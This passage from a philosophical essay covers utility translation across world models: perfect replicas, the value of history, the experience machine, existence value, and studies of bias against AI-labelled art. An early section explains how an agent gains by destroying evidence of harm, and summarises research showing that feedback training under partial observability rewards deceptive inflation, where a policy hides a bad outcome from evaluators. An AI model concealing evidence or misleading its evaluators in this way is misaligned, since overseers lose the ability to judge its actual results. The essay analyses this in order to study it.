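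Let each year of torture have a utility of −1. Some boxes keep a log that an inspector may open at any time, and others keep none. Suppose one in a hundred boxes without a log holds a victim. For an observer who can act, two states belong to the same class only if they give the same predictions whatever the observer does. An inspector who opened a log could tell whether it recorded torture or an empty box, so the two cases stay in separate classes while the log exists and merge if it is burned.

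How much the agent gains by burning it depends on when the utility function applies. The function might score only the world's final state, giving −50 if the torture took place and 0 if it did not. Or it might score each year as it passes and add up the results.

| What happens | True utility | Class averages, final state only | Class averages, summed year by year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No torture, no log | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
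| Torture, log kept | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| Torture, log burned after 50 years | −50 | −0.5 | −50 |
| Torture, no log at any time | −50 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If only the final state counts, an agent that has just finished torturing somebody gains 49.5 by burning the log, even though this does nothing for the victim. Scoring year by year removes this reward, because burning the log doesn't change the scores of earlier years. The log existed in each of the 50 years, so each year still counts as −1.

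The agent still does better by being secretive from the start. A box without a log scores −0.01 a year whatever is inside it. The reader's box gets the same score, provided nobody can open it before it destroys the evidence, because no observation will ever depend on its contents. If the agent gets any benefit from the torture, carrying it out scores higher under the translated utility function than refraining.

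Summing over time does not help if someone estimates the whole sum afterwards. Lang and colleagues show this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems to behave in ways that human evaluators prefer. In one of their examples, an episode starts in a bad or good state and ends in a neutral one. The evaluator recognises the neutral state but cannot tell the other two apart. From the bad state, the agent can go straight to the neutral state or pass through the good one first.

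Suppose the bad state is worth −10, the good one 1 and the neutral one 0. After a bad start, the detour totals −9, which is better than the −10 from going straight to the neutral state. The detour produces a longer record that is possible only after a bad start, so the evaluator correctly scores it −9. The direct route leaves the same record as a good start. If the evaluator treats the two starts as equally likely given that record, it gives a score of −4.5, the average of −10 and 1. Training therefore favours the direct route, even though it is worse, because its record hides the bad start.

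Lang and colleagues also prove that if each state always produces the same observation, and the policy that looks best is not the best one, then it has a larger average overestimate or a smaller average underestimate than the best policy. They call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, because the agent gives up real value to make a better impression. The proof uses the fact that a policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. This difference is larger for the policy that looks best, because its apparent value is at least as high as the best policy's and its true value is lower. By this definition, even refusing the guard is deceptive inflation, although the curator conceals nothing, because the fixed table overestimates by 0.9 on average without the guard and by 0.09 with one.

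An agent that maximises E[U | history, action] has no such incentive. Its history includes the torture, so it expects −50 with or without the log.

### The argument that the translation must discard

One can set out the case for discarding the erased distinctions in four premises:

1. The classes of the predictive quotient are enough to predict everything the agent will observe.
2. The agent can base its actions only on what it has observed and done.
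3. **Whatever is enough to predict the agent's observations is enough to choose its actions.** (This premise fails.)
4. A translated utility function only has to guide the agent's actions.

The conclusion is that the classes are all a translated utility function needs, and that it must discard any difference within them.

Premise 1 is true by construction, and *Computational Mechanics* gives the matching theorem for causal states. Premise 2 is also true. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey, agrees that a policy has to be a function of the observable history, because the agent has no access to the sequence of actual states. But the survey adds that one generally evaluates the agent's performance on that sequence of states. Limits on an agent's inputs do not restrict what it can try to bring about. Premise 4 is debatable, since people also use utility functions to judge how well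 things went, but the argument fails even if one grants it.

The closed room is a counterexample to premise 3. The forecast for the lamp is the same with and without the guard, yet hiring the guard is better by 0.4. Baisero and Amato prove the general point using a world with only one possible observation. Every forecast there is the same, but the expected reward can still change with the agent's history, so no function of the forecast, linear or not, can reproduce that reward.

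Premise 3 holds for agents such as AIXI, whose utility is a sum of future rewards they will observe. Predicting these agents' observations includes predicting their utility, which makes the premise tempting. But defending the premise by allowing only such utilities assumes the conclusion, because it excludes a preference for the original painting.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents does not fix the argument either, because a variable without a guaranteed translation may still translate well.

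If the new model has no states finer than the classes, the constancy criterion applies and the loss is real. But the agent could have kept a finer model, which would have taken more memory and relied on probabilities that the agent cannot check.

### What the agent can observe and what it can affect

The cases so far differ in whether the agent can observe a fact and whether it can affect that fact. Here, an agent can observe a fact if the fact changes the probability of something the agent will see. It can affect a fact if one of its available actions changes the probability of that fact.

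| | The agent can affect it | The agent cannot affect it |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent can observe it** | Whether a picture hangs on the wall; whether a box with a log holds a victim | A past theft that the museum's ledger records |
| **The agent cannot observe it** | Whether a thief swaps the painting for a perfect replica behind the lamp; whether a sealed box will hold a victim; the lives of colonists on a ship that has yet to leave | A past wrong that left no trace; people in regions that no signal from here can reach |

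The colonists come from Yudkowsky's essay. He imagines launching a spaceship at nearly the speed of light towards a distant supercluster of galaxies. By the time its passengers have founded a colony, the expansion of the universe will prevent their messages from reaching home. He asks whether the launch is worth the effort for the sake of the people who will live happily there.

Merging does no damage in the top row, because the quotient keeps any difference that affects what the agent will see. The damage to choices is in the lower left, where the agent's actions matter but a fixed table gives every result the same value. Whether an agent may drop facts it can neither observe nor affect is a separate question. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* describes how an AI system might learn such a table from a person. The system shows the person pictures of possible worlds and asks for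 a ranking. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include mass graves, but misses a genocide that the pictures do not show. The system may then conclude that the person minds only killings that are reported in the news. Preventing the hidden genocide would then appear to use resources for no benefit.

A case can also move between cells over time. The sealed box is in the lower left until its builder closes it, and in the lower right once nobody can open it or stop the machine. The colonists are in the lower left until the launch, and perhaps for as long afterwards as a signal from home can still reach them. The decision to launch therefore has to use a utility function that already distinguishes a thriving colony from a dead one. If that function has merged the two, the launch affects utility only through the price of the ship.

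## What separates an original from a perfect replica

A perfect replica is an object that no physical test, now or later, can tell from the original. The test may be anything physics allows, including one that nobody has invented yet. A newly made canvas usually contains more carbon-14 than an old one, for example, so the replica's carbon must have the older proportion, and a laboratory will then date the replica to the painter's lifetime. Every crack and fingerprint must match too. A thief's footprint on the gallery floor would also give an exchange away, so the ideal case assumes that nothing around the paintings recorded it. (Quantum mechanics rules out a machine that copies any unknown state exactly. It does allow two objects to be in the same state, which is all the definition needs.)

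The original and a perfect replica differ only in how they came to be where they are. A continuous path through space and time connects the original to the studio where the painter worked on it, while the replica's path leads back to the copyist's workshop.

### Why the particles make no difference

It is tempting to add that the original consists of its own atoms and the replica of others. But particles of the same kind have no identity that could make this a difference in their present condition. The quantum state of two electrons is a function ψ(x₁, x₂) of two positions, and exchanging the electrons only changes its sign:

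ψ(x₂, x₁) = −ψ(x₁, x₂).

Probabilities depend on |ψ|², so the sign doesn't affect any prediction. Physicists therefore treat the two expressions as one physical state. For photons, even the sign stays the same.

Besides our failure to find labels on particles, there is statistical evidence that they lack individual identities. Suppose a warm cavity contains two photons, and each can be in either of two states with the same energy. If photons were individuals, like coins, there would be four equally likely arrangements, two of which would put one photon in each state, so the probability of finding one in each would be 1/2. The probability is 1/3, because there are only three equally likely arrangements: both in the first state, both in the second, or one in each. Planck's law of thermal radiation depends on counting them this way. A philosopher can still insist that photons have hidden identities,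 but no law or measurement uses them.

If the original hangs on the wall and the replica lies in the storeroom in exactly the same internal condition, swapping them leaves the physical state unchanged, because each particle only trades places with its counterpart. A world model that describes only the present arrangement of matter therefore has a single state for both arrangements, and the curator's preference is lost before anyone groups states by their predictions. The hidden states "original on the wall" and "copy on the wall" can differ only if they stand for two different histories.

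Bradford (2024), in *Irreplaceable Value*, makes a related point about the patina on an old Shaker chair. All atoms are billions of years old, so their age cannot make the patina special. It is special because this dirt has spent two centuries on this chair. Quantum mechanics allows large objects to have such individual histories. Two paintings in different rooms do not overlap, so one can track each of them over time without telling their electrons apart.

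### Valuing an object for its history

G. E. Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what it is like in itself, so two things exactly alike must have the same intrinsic value. If this is the only value a painting can have for its own sake, the original and the replica are equally valuable. The utility function then gives both histories the same number, and merging them loses nothing. Merging does damage only if an object's history can also count toward its value.

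Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, separated two contrasts that philosophers had treated as one. The first is between intrinsic value, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic value, which it has because of its relations to other things. The second is between final value, which a thing has as an end, and instrumental value, which it has as a means. Something can therefore be valuable as an end because of its relations to other things. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen has served its purpose, and nothing in its material sets it apart, but Kagan suggests that the world would be poorer without it.

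Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, accept Korsgaard's conclusion but find a gap in her argument. She says that an end can get its value from people's interest in it, which is external to it, but they reply that people might still be interested in the object purely for what it is like in itself. Similarly, the rules of chess come from human convention, but whether a move is legal depends on the position on the board. A better case needs an object that people value *for* one of its relations, and they offer an original work of art, which has the right causal connection to the artist, and a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. They also consider a wilderness that humans have never touched. Like the painting behind the closed door, it would keep its value even if nobody could ever reach it.

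Robert Elliot's "Faking Nature" (1982) applied the idea to damaged land. According to Light's *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature* (1998), Elliot compared ecological restoration to art forgery and argued that restored nature cannot reproduce the value of the original. Light rejects the analogy and argues that malicious restoration should be morally judged separately from other kinds. Scoville's *Historical Environmental Values* (2013) describes the two general positions behind such disputes. An end-state view values nature for properties such as diversity, so a perfect restoration would satisfy it completely. A historical view also counts how nature came about.

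Everything has a history, though, even a penny, and most of these histories don't matter to anyone. Matthes (2013), in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, therefore asks what makes a particular history valuable. He imagines a man who keeps every object he has ever handled because each has its own past. The man mistakes differences between objects for differences in value. In Bradford's solution, a historical fact matters when it supports a more general valuable property. Michelangelo's having painted a ceiling is a fact that no new ceiling can acquire, and it supports a property such as being the product of great talent. The penny's scratches support no such property. A curator who wants to translate a preference for the original must likewise specify the relevant fact, as in "the canvas the painter worked on", because "this very canvas" only identifies the object.

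More than one object can also share a valuable history. Matthes borrows Christopher Grau's example of someone who values the guitars that Jimi Hendrix played and would gladly exchange one for another. Matthes also imagines a grandfather's ring that spontaneously splits in two. Both rings share the whole history up to the split, so we have no basis for preferring either. A perfect replica made in a workshop looks just like these rings but lacks their history.

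Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. This bias would be a reason not to burn the original to make room for an equally good replica. But once the replica exists, the bias favours keeping it too, so it gives no reason to prefer the original. That preference requires the other kind of attachment Cohen describes, in which a person values something because of its special relation to them. Cohen had carried the same eraser throughout his academic career and would not have accepted an identical one: "I want my eraser, with its history."

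### The case for treating the replica as equal

In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Tucker argues that objects like these do not have final value. Lincoln's pen matters because it helped bring about emancipation, which was good, so the pen's value derives from the value of emancipation. The main accounts of final value from Korsgaard's allies exclude value derived in this way. Tucker concludes that the pen has sentimental value, which is relative to a person and is roughly a capacity to stir that person's feelings.

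A reply in *Final Value and Fitting Attitudes* (2016) separates the reason for caring about something from the kind of care it deserves. The history of emancipation may explain why people should care about the pen, but they may still be right to care about it for its own sake. The reply contrasts the pen with an X-ray of a healthy bone, which people care about only for the health it indicates, so any equally informative image would do. They would not accept another pen in the same way, just as the curator refuses a perfect copy.

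The reply is convincing within its limits, but utility translation doesn't depend on who is right, because an agent's preferences can be sentimental. Tucker's definition still creates a problem for the curator, because if sentimental value is a capacity to stir feelings, a replica that everybody takes for the original has as much of it as the original did. Matthes avoids this problem by asking which feelings are appropriate. A stranger's ring may move a son who mistakenly believes it was his father's, but his feeling is inappropriate because the belief is false.

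Another objection is that the preference for originals is a rule of thumb. Copies are usually worse than the originals, as the Caracas forgery was with its acrylic paint and missing stripe, so people who insist on originals tend to get better things. According to this objection, they then mistakenly apply the same rule to perfect copies.

This could well explain how the preference arose, but Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out, in discussing Diana's dress, that the cause of an attitude does not settle what kind of attitude it is. Parental love may have evolved because it helped to spread genes, but parents do not love their children as a means of spreading genes. The objection works against a collector who no longer minds having the copy after hearing that it is perfect, but not against one who understands the situation and still minds. Experiments with duplicates can show how many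 people are of each sort, but translating a particular agent's utility function requires finding out which sort that agent is.

What carries the value is also a matter of considerable debate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*. Some philosophers hold that only facts or states of affairs can be good for their own sake, so the value belongs to the fact that the painter's canvas still exists. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that the canvas's own value comes first, because its existence is valuable only if the canvas is. The dispute matters little here, because on either view a utility function can give 10 to a history in which the painter's canvas hangs in the museum.

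It matters more whether the utility function can take the past into account at all. Martin (1979), in *The Concept of the Irreplaceable*, argued that utilitarianism cannot justify preserving objects that are irreplaceable because of their history. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, answers that consequentialists can count historical significance as a source of final value. Martin's conclusion holds for a utility function defined over present arrangements of matter, but a function defined over histories can assign value to an object's past, as Sass's answer requires.

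### Goodman's argument from future differences

Nelson Goodman's *Languages of Art* (1968) defends the original without valuing its history for its own sake. Goodman argued that even if a viewer cannot tell a Rembrandt from a copy by looking, knowing which is which should affect how the viewer looks at them now, because the viewer may later learn to see a difference, and looking now is training for that. Ordinary forgeries support his argument. Han van Meegeren's fakes passed for Vermeers in the 1930s and 1940s, but became much easier to recognise once people had a group of known Van Meegerens for comparison.

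The argument assumes that the two paintings may lead to different observations:

P(future observations | original) ≠ P(future observations | copy).

If the observer could learn to tell the paintings apart, as Goodman's argument assumes, the predictive quotient already keeps them separate. By definition, no observer could learn to distinguish a perfect replica from the original, so in that case the argument gives the curator no reason to prefer the original.

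In practice, a curator would not know that a copy was perfect. Suppose she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it has a flaw a trained eye could find. Her model then contains an original, a flawed copy and a perfect copy. The quotient merges the original with the perfect copy and keeps the flawed copy separate. Goodman gives her a reason to keep looking for the flaw. That reason weakens as the search goes on without success, but her preference for the painter's own canvas may stay as strong as before.

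### Duplicated persons

Suppose a machine makes a perfect replica of a sleeping woman, painlessly destroys the original and puts the replica in her bed. The replica wakes with the woman's memories and sincerely believes that she married the man beside her. He cannot detect the change. Unlike a replica of a painting, this replica is an observer too, but her own experience gives her no evidence of what happened.

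The bare fact that his wife was a particular person gives the husband no reason to mind that a replica has replaced her. Matthes quotes Niko Kolodny's remark that "She is Jane" merely identifies someone with herself. Kolodny locates the reason for love in a relationship, with its history of shared activity and concern, and the replica took no part in that history. But she shares the husband's life from the first morning. After thirty years they would have a long history of their own, which on Kolodny's account would also give him a reason to love her.

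Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers a reason to care less about the replacement from the wife's side. Suppose that either half of a patient's brain could sustain her whole mental life. If surgeons transplanted one half into a new body and the other half died, she would survive. If they transplanted both halves into separate bodies, each of the two resulting people would be related to her just as the single survivor would have been. They cannot both be her, because they are two people, and nothing favours one over the other. Yet this outcome can hardly be as bad for her as death. Parfit concluded that psychological continuity, not identity, is what matters in survival. By this he meant overlapping chains of memory, intention and character, and he thought that any cause of this continuity would do. On his view, destruction followed by exact replication is about as good as ordinary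 survival.

For someone who accepts this, the wife's survival is no reason to give the two histories different utilities, though the husband could still distinguish them because of the marriage. For someone who rejects it, one history contains a death and the other an ordinary night's sleep. Because the predictive quotient gives both the same utility, this person loses a much more important distinction than the curator does.

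Parfit's argument is not reassuring in this way if the machine leaves the wife alive and she wakes in a locked room. She and her replica immediately begin to have different experiences, so they soon stop being perfect replicas. For a husband who will never learn of the room, the quotient still merges this history with one in which nothing happened. The merged histories now differ in whether a woman is imprisoned, and one can object to ignoring that difference without holding any view about personal identity.

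### Exchange, destruction and forgetting

What became of the original also matters for the paintings. Someone may swap the original and the replica while both survive, someone may burn one of them, or everybody may forget which is which. Suppose no other trace remains in any of these cases. For each, the table gives a pair of histories that the predictive quotient merges, and what a record of the past would need to contain to separate them. Such a record consists of past time slices, each the complete physical state of the museum at an earlier moment.

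| What happened | Histories that the quotient merges | What the past slices must show |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Original on the wall, replica in storage; replica on the wall, original in storage | The paintings changing places |
| Destruction | Original burnt, replica on the wall; replica burnt, original on the wall | The path of each painting up to the fire |
| Forgetting | Original on the left, replica on the right; replica on the left, original on the right | An unbroken path from the studio to one of the paintings |

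One early slice is not enough in any of these cases. Slices from closing time and the next morning look the same whether or not a thief swapped the paintings overnight, so the slices have to be close enough together to follow the paintings as they move. For Matthes's ring, even a complete series would show only one ring becoming two, because there is no further fact about which is the original.

After an exchange, a preference for the painter's canvas to exist, wherever it is, survives the merging because it gives both histories the same utility, but the curator's preference for having it on the wall does not. After a fire, both preferences are lost, since the canvas exists in only one of the merged histories. An ordinary visitor's quotient also merges the history in which the original burned with one in which nobody made a replica or lit a fire. A full description of present matter would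 separate those two, because only one of them contains ashes.

Forgetting removes the difference for more observers. While the thief remembers the exchange, the difference remains in the quotient of anyone who might hear a confession. Once nobody remembers and no record exists, it disappears from everyone's quotient. A model with past slices still contains the fact of which painting is the original, but the curator can only give each painting a probability of one half. Hanging either one has the same expected utility, so her preference for the original no longer helps her choose which to hang. It can still guide other decisions. If the survival of the original is worth 10 and its loss 0, keeping both paintings is worth 10 and burning one at random is worth 5. Before the exchange was forgotten, the preference could also have justified paying for a label, by the same reasoning as paying for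 the guard.

Adding past slices to the model restores these differences only if each class of histories must determine the past slices as well as the future observations. Histories with different slices then fall into different classes, even though no observer will ever check those slices. If the slices are only extra hidden variables, the quotient discards them, because it still puts histories with the same forecast into one class.

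Even then, provenance lacks the guaranteed translation that a natural latent has. If the record is split at midnight, and the paintings may have been swapped both before and after, the earlier half shows where the original was at midnight but not where it went next. The later half shows any swap after midnight but not which painting came from the studio. Neither half alone identifies the painting now on the wall, so the redundancy condition fails, and a new model that fits the whole record may still leave out which painting is the original.

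## Evidence that people value origin and things they will never observe

We can study empirically how many people share the curator's preference and what they mean by it. Psychologists have offered children copies of their own blankets and told adults that a computer wrote the story they were given. Economists have asked households what they would pay to protect seabirds that most of the respondents will never see.

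People can't react to an exchange they never learn about, so no experiment can record their reaction. Researchers tell subjects where something came from, sometimes falsely, and measure what difference this makes. The results therefore describe attitudes to what people believe about its origin. This limitation is less serious for utility translation than it may seem, because the curator also arrives at her utilities of 10 and 2 by thinking about both histories rather than living through them.

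Interpreting a preference for the original is harder. Someone may value its origin as such, or may suspect that the copy has a flaw that will show one day, and the predictive quotient already keeps a flawed copy separate. They may also be acting from habit or hoping to impress somebody.

### Copying machines and duplicated paintings

Hood and Bloom (2008), in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, tested young children with a machine that could supposedly copy any object. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, the machine was a conjurer's cabinet and the children were three to six years old. The children were less willing to swap an attachment object, such as the blanket they slept with, for a copy than to swap a favourite toy. In another study, children often valued a possession of Queen Elizabeth II more than its copy,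 but they showed no such bias for another kind of valuable object.

That last comparison matters most here because children who simply distrusted the machine should have marked down every copy, and they didn't. It is less clear what they thought the copies lacked. The university's summary suggests that children credit the blanket with a unique "essence". Such an essence would be part of the blanket's present condition, which a perfect replica shares, so a child who wants the essence is mistaken about what the copy lacks. A child who wants the blanket that was there every night is not mistaken, because the copy wasn't there.

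Children may also doubt that a machine can copy everything. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom showed five- and six-year-olds a live hamster and then its apparent duplicate. Scientific American reported that most children thought the second hamster shared physical traits such as a broken tooth, but about half thought it would not share the first one's memories. When the experimenters introduced the original as "Dax", about 70 percent doubted that its mental traits had carried over. Adults who recoil from the replica of the sleeping wife may have a similar doubt. If so, they are rejecting the premise that the replica is perfect.

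*Art and authenticity* (Newman and Bloom, 2012) tested two explanations of why original works of art are worth more than duplicates. One is that the original is the product of a unique creative act (performance), and the other is that the artist physically touched it (contagion). The five experiments used hypothetical stories in which somebody duplicates an original, and varied the object (a painting or a piece of furniture, for example) and how the original and the duplicate were made. The Psychologist, summarising the results, concluded that people value originals partly for each reason.

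Both are facts about the past, so both could support the curator's preference. But contagion is ambiguous in the same way as the children's essence. A buyer may care that the painter's hand touched this canvas, or may imagine that something of the painter is still in it. *The Mind in the Object* proposes a rival mechanism, the expression of a human mind in a material object, and reports that its results could not be explained by touch, creative performance, uniqueness or scarcity. The effect appeared for symbolic objects but not for functional or purely aesthetic ones. Scarcity could not support the curator's preference anyway, because the original and a perfect replica are equally common.

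The strength of the preference also varies between cultures. *Individualism and the Extended-Self* (Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues, 2014) compared respondents in the United States and India. The Americans placed more value on authentic items connected with a particular person, such as a sweater or an artwork, but the two groups valued an authentic dinosaur bone or moon rock equally. The agreement about moon rocks is weak evidence about replicas, since a fake moon rock would normally differ in composition. The difference over sweaters suggests that people learn at least part of their concern for an object's personal history. This doesn't make the concern mistaken, but it is evidence against treating it as a fixed feature of human preferences.

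### Pictures, stories and songs with an AI label

Generative AI lets researchers hold a work fixed and change only what people believe about its maker. In *Where does the bias begin?*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) generated 200 paintings and asked more than 240 people to pick out the AI-made picture from pairs that also contained a human-made one. They kept 94 paintings that people could not pick out at a rate reliably better than chance. In the first experiment, 65 participants then rated pairs of these paintings, one labelled as human-made and the other as AI-made. Each painting had each label equally often, so visible flaws could not favour either label. Participants still liked the pictures less when they had the AI label.

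The gap was much smaller when participants had to hold a four-digit number in mind while looking, which left them less attention for interpreting the picture. It also shrank when each painting came with a description of about thirty words. The label therefore seems to work largely by changing how people interpret a picture. This complicates the comparison with the curator, because participants reported their own experience of liking a picture, while she cares which canvas is on the wall, whatever anyone feels about it.

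De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, combined the results of earlier experiments in a meta-analysis:

| What participants judged | Studies | Effect sizes | Average effect of learning that AI was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic visual qualities, such as colour | 6 | 16 | Small, negative |
| Feeling and liking | 27 | 94 | Small, negative |
| Meaning, such as profundity and creativity | 26 | 49 | Moderate, negative |

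The results varied widely, and de Rooij doubts that the bias is a permanent feature of how people look at art. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, reports that the bias was weaker among younger participants, and weaker in laboratories and galleries than online. Many of the experiments also presented AI as an independent artist, which is not how most artists use it.

The largest set of experiments concerns writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. Participants rated writing 6.2 percent lower on average when they believed AI was involved, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. In one experiment with 2,753 participants, average enjoyment of third-person stories was 5.01 out of 7 with a human label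 and 4.77 with an AI label. For first-person stories, the averages were 5.32 and 4.89.

In another experiment, the team gave 1,572 participants prize-winning stories from a human writing competition. The AI label lowered the stories' appeal by 0.393 points, and a label naming a human who had used AI lowered it by 0.390. Real differences in quality cannot explain this, since the words were the same, but participants may have read more critically because they expected flaws in writing that involved AI. Perceived authenticity statistically accounted for the effect in every experiment that measured it. That fits a concern with origin, but people may also call a story inauthentic because they already dislike it.

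The team also ran one test with real money, described in the *Online Appendix*, in which 864 participants could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another sample. The label did not significantly change how many did. This is weak evidence that the penalty affects what people say but not what they do, because the label also had no significant overall effect on appeal in that experiment, except when the researchers gave the AI a name and a human-like description.

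Results for music are less consistent. Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, played 300 people eight instrumental clips, half by human composers and half by AI, and labeled them independently of the true composer. Participants imagined a story during 57 percent of the clips labeled as human and 50 percent of those labeled as AI. The actual composer made no significant difference. But Hedrih (2025), in *An “AI” label fails to trigger negative bias*, describes an experiment in which 64 students in Singapore reported more positive emotion when AI-made pop songs were labeled as AI. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *When Music is Made by AI*, found no penalty for AI-made electronic dance music in an experiment with 425 participants. In a later experiment with 1,248 participants, people who didn't know the origin slightly preferred the AI songs, but disclosing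 it reduced both their appreciation and what they would pay. Pop listeners accounted for most of that drop, the team explains in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They’re Told It’s AI*.

The best support for signalling comes from three studies by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe. In them, 88 percent of consumers said they preferred human-made music, but after a minute of listening they rated the same song equally highly under either label. They were still 15 to 25 percent less willing to endorse it when it was labelled as AI-made. "They like it, they just don't want to be seen liking it," Poe says in the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026). But reputation can't be the whole explanation, because according to *Liking Without Endorsing*, listeners were also less willing to replay the AI-labelled songs, which they could do in private.

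*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyses an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 unlabelled pictures was made by a human. The median participant got 60 percent right. After allowing for differences between pictures and between people, participants were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if they had named it as a favourite. Whatever their opinion of AI art, between a third and two fifths of participants had an AI-made favourite that they thought was human work. They are like a museum visitor who admires a copy, thinking it is the original. If they care about origin itself, they have already lost something, but the loss would not show up in any rating they gave before learning the truth.

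These labels all differ in the kind of maker they name, but the curator cares about one particular canvas. An AI label may also prompt objections to lost jobs or to the use of artists' work in training, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. So the experiments support her specific preference less well than they support the broad claim that beliefs about origin affect how people value things they cannot otherwise tell apart.

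### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) asks readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experiences they wanted. A person using it would float in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in, and concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

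A life in Nozick's machine and a real life with the same experiences give the person living them identical observations, so that person's predictive quotient merges the two. Because the machine offers better experiences than ordinary life, someone who refuses it is willing to give up pleasure for a difference they would never notice afterwards.

Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, suspected that people were refusing a change rather than defending reality, so he reversed the choice. Students imagined learning that they had spent their whole lives in such a machine, then decided whether to stay or go back to reality. He told each of three groups of 24 students something different about the real life that awaited them.

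| The real life outside | Would stay in the machine | Would return to reality |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| No description | 46% | 54% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

Half turned down Monaco, though hardly anyone should have if people cared greatly about reality as such. Status quo bias, an attachment to a familiar life, would explain this. But it can't easily explain why about half of the students who got no description wanted to leave, since someone who cared only about experience and preferred the familiar should have stayed. Curiosity may account for some of them. The groups are also small. With 24 people, a result of 54 percent is compatible with a true figure from about 34 to 74 percent.

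In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers argues that status quo bias best explains why people usually refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. In a later survey, he asked people to choose for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so neither option was the status quo. The share choosing the machine was 40 percentage points higher than in Nozick's original case. Choosing for someone else and removing distracting details produced much of that difference, and balancing the status quo added 12 points.

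Basil Smith replied that a preference for one's existing life need not be a bias. *Experience machine experiments*, a further survey, takes up his suggestion that people reasonably want to keep the relationships they have. If Smith is right, some refusals express a preference for particular people, and the person in the tank again cannot observe whether those people are real. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, offers risk aversion as another explanation and points to the fulfilment people find in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

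The surveys undermine Nozick's assumption that nearly everyone values reality above pleasant experience, but they don't show that nobody does. A person who still refuses the experience machine once familiarity and risk are controlled for has a preference that the predictive quotient would erase.

### Paying for what one will never see

Economists have studied similar preferences about wilderness. John Krutilla's "Conservation Reconsidered" (1967) observed that many people get satisfaction from knowing that part of wild North America remains, even if they would hate to go there. Economists now call this existence value. Because people don't have to buy anything to get this satisfaction, economists estimate its value with contingent valuation, which means asking people whether they would accept a given cost to protect something.

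In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska's Prince William Sound. Working for the state of Alaska, Richard Carson and colleagues then interviewed 1,043 people across the United States. Interviewers described a programme of escort ships that would prevent another such spill for ten years, and asked whether respondents would vote for it if their household had to pay a one-time tax. The tax ranged from $10 to $120 across respondents. The median household was willing to pay about $30, or roughly $2.8 billion for the whole country.

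A similar survey followed the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 in the Gulf of Mexico. Bishop, Boyle and colleagues (2017), in *Putting a Value on Injuries to Natural Assets*, estimated that households would pay an average of at least $153 to prevent the same damage in future, or $17.2 billion in total. These figures aren't all existence value, because the damage included lost recreation.

Critics doubted that such answers measure the value of the thing protected. In a study by William Desvousges and colleagues, funded by Exxon, people said what they would pay to keep migratory birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. Those told that the measure would save 2,000 birds offered $80 on average, those told 20,000 offered $78, and those told 200,000 offered $88. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch proposed that people in such surveys are buying moral satisfaction. If so, they value their own sense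 of having helped, which they can observe, so the predictive quotient would keep it.

Defenders answered that the bird survey gave respondents little reason to distinguish the cases. It also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, and someone who cares whether the species thrives could reasonably treat these alike. A 1997 review by Carson found that in most studies that varied the amount protected, people offered more for more protection. In the Deepwater Horizon survey, respondents who read about a smaller set of injuries would pay $136, compared with $153 for the full set. The difference is in the right direction, but it doesn't show whether $17 is an adequate price for the additional animals.

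Even if respondents answer sincerely, the things they will never see directly may still affect what they observe. A household in Ohio may never visit Alaska, but it can read about the next spill. For an observer who follows the news, the quotient would usually keep a clean coast and an oily one separate. The surveys are therefore good evidence that people care about more than their own use of a place, but only indirect evidence that they care about facts that will never affect what they observe.

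### A choice that would separate the explanations

None of these studies isolates the curator's preference, but a fairly simple choice would come close. Suppose a woman owns her late father's watch, and a firm has made a copy that matches it except for lacking a tiny defect in the original's spring. She must privately choose which of the two will be destroyed tonight, and then take a drug that permanently erases her memory of the decision. Saving the original costs her ten dollars, deducted from an account she never checks.

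If she feared hidden flaws, she would save the copy. Nobody else will learn what she chose, so she can't be protecting her reputation, and she won't remember having been loyal to her father. Habit is harder to rule out, but we could suggest to her that her preference is only a rule of thumb and let her choose again. If she still chooses the original, the natural conclusion is that she values its history.

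The existing evidence makes it likely that some people would pay for differences they cannot observe, though it doesn't show how many. Distrust of copies does not easily explain why the children accepted some copies but not others, and the prize-winning stories rule out real differences in quality as an explanation. Signalling and familiarity explain much of the music results and the refusals of the machine, but probably not all.

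The number of people who would pay matters mainly to a designer who wants to use one translation procedure for everyone and hopes that nobody will miss the distinctions it erases.

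## People and places beyond the cosmological horizon

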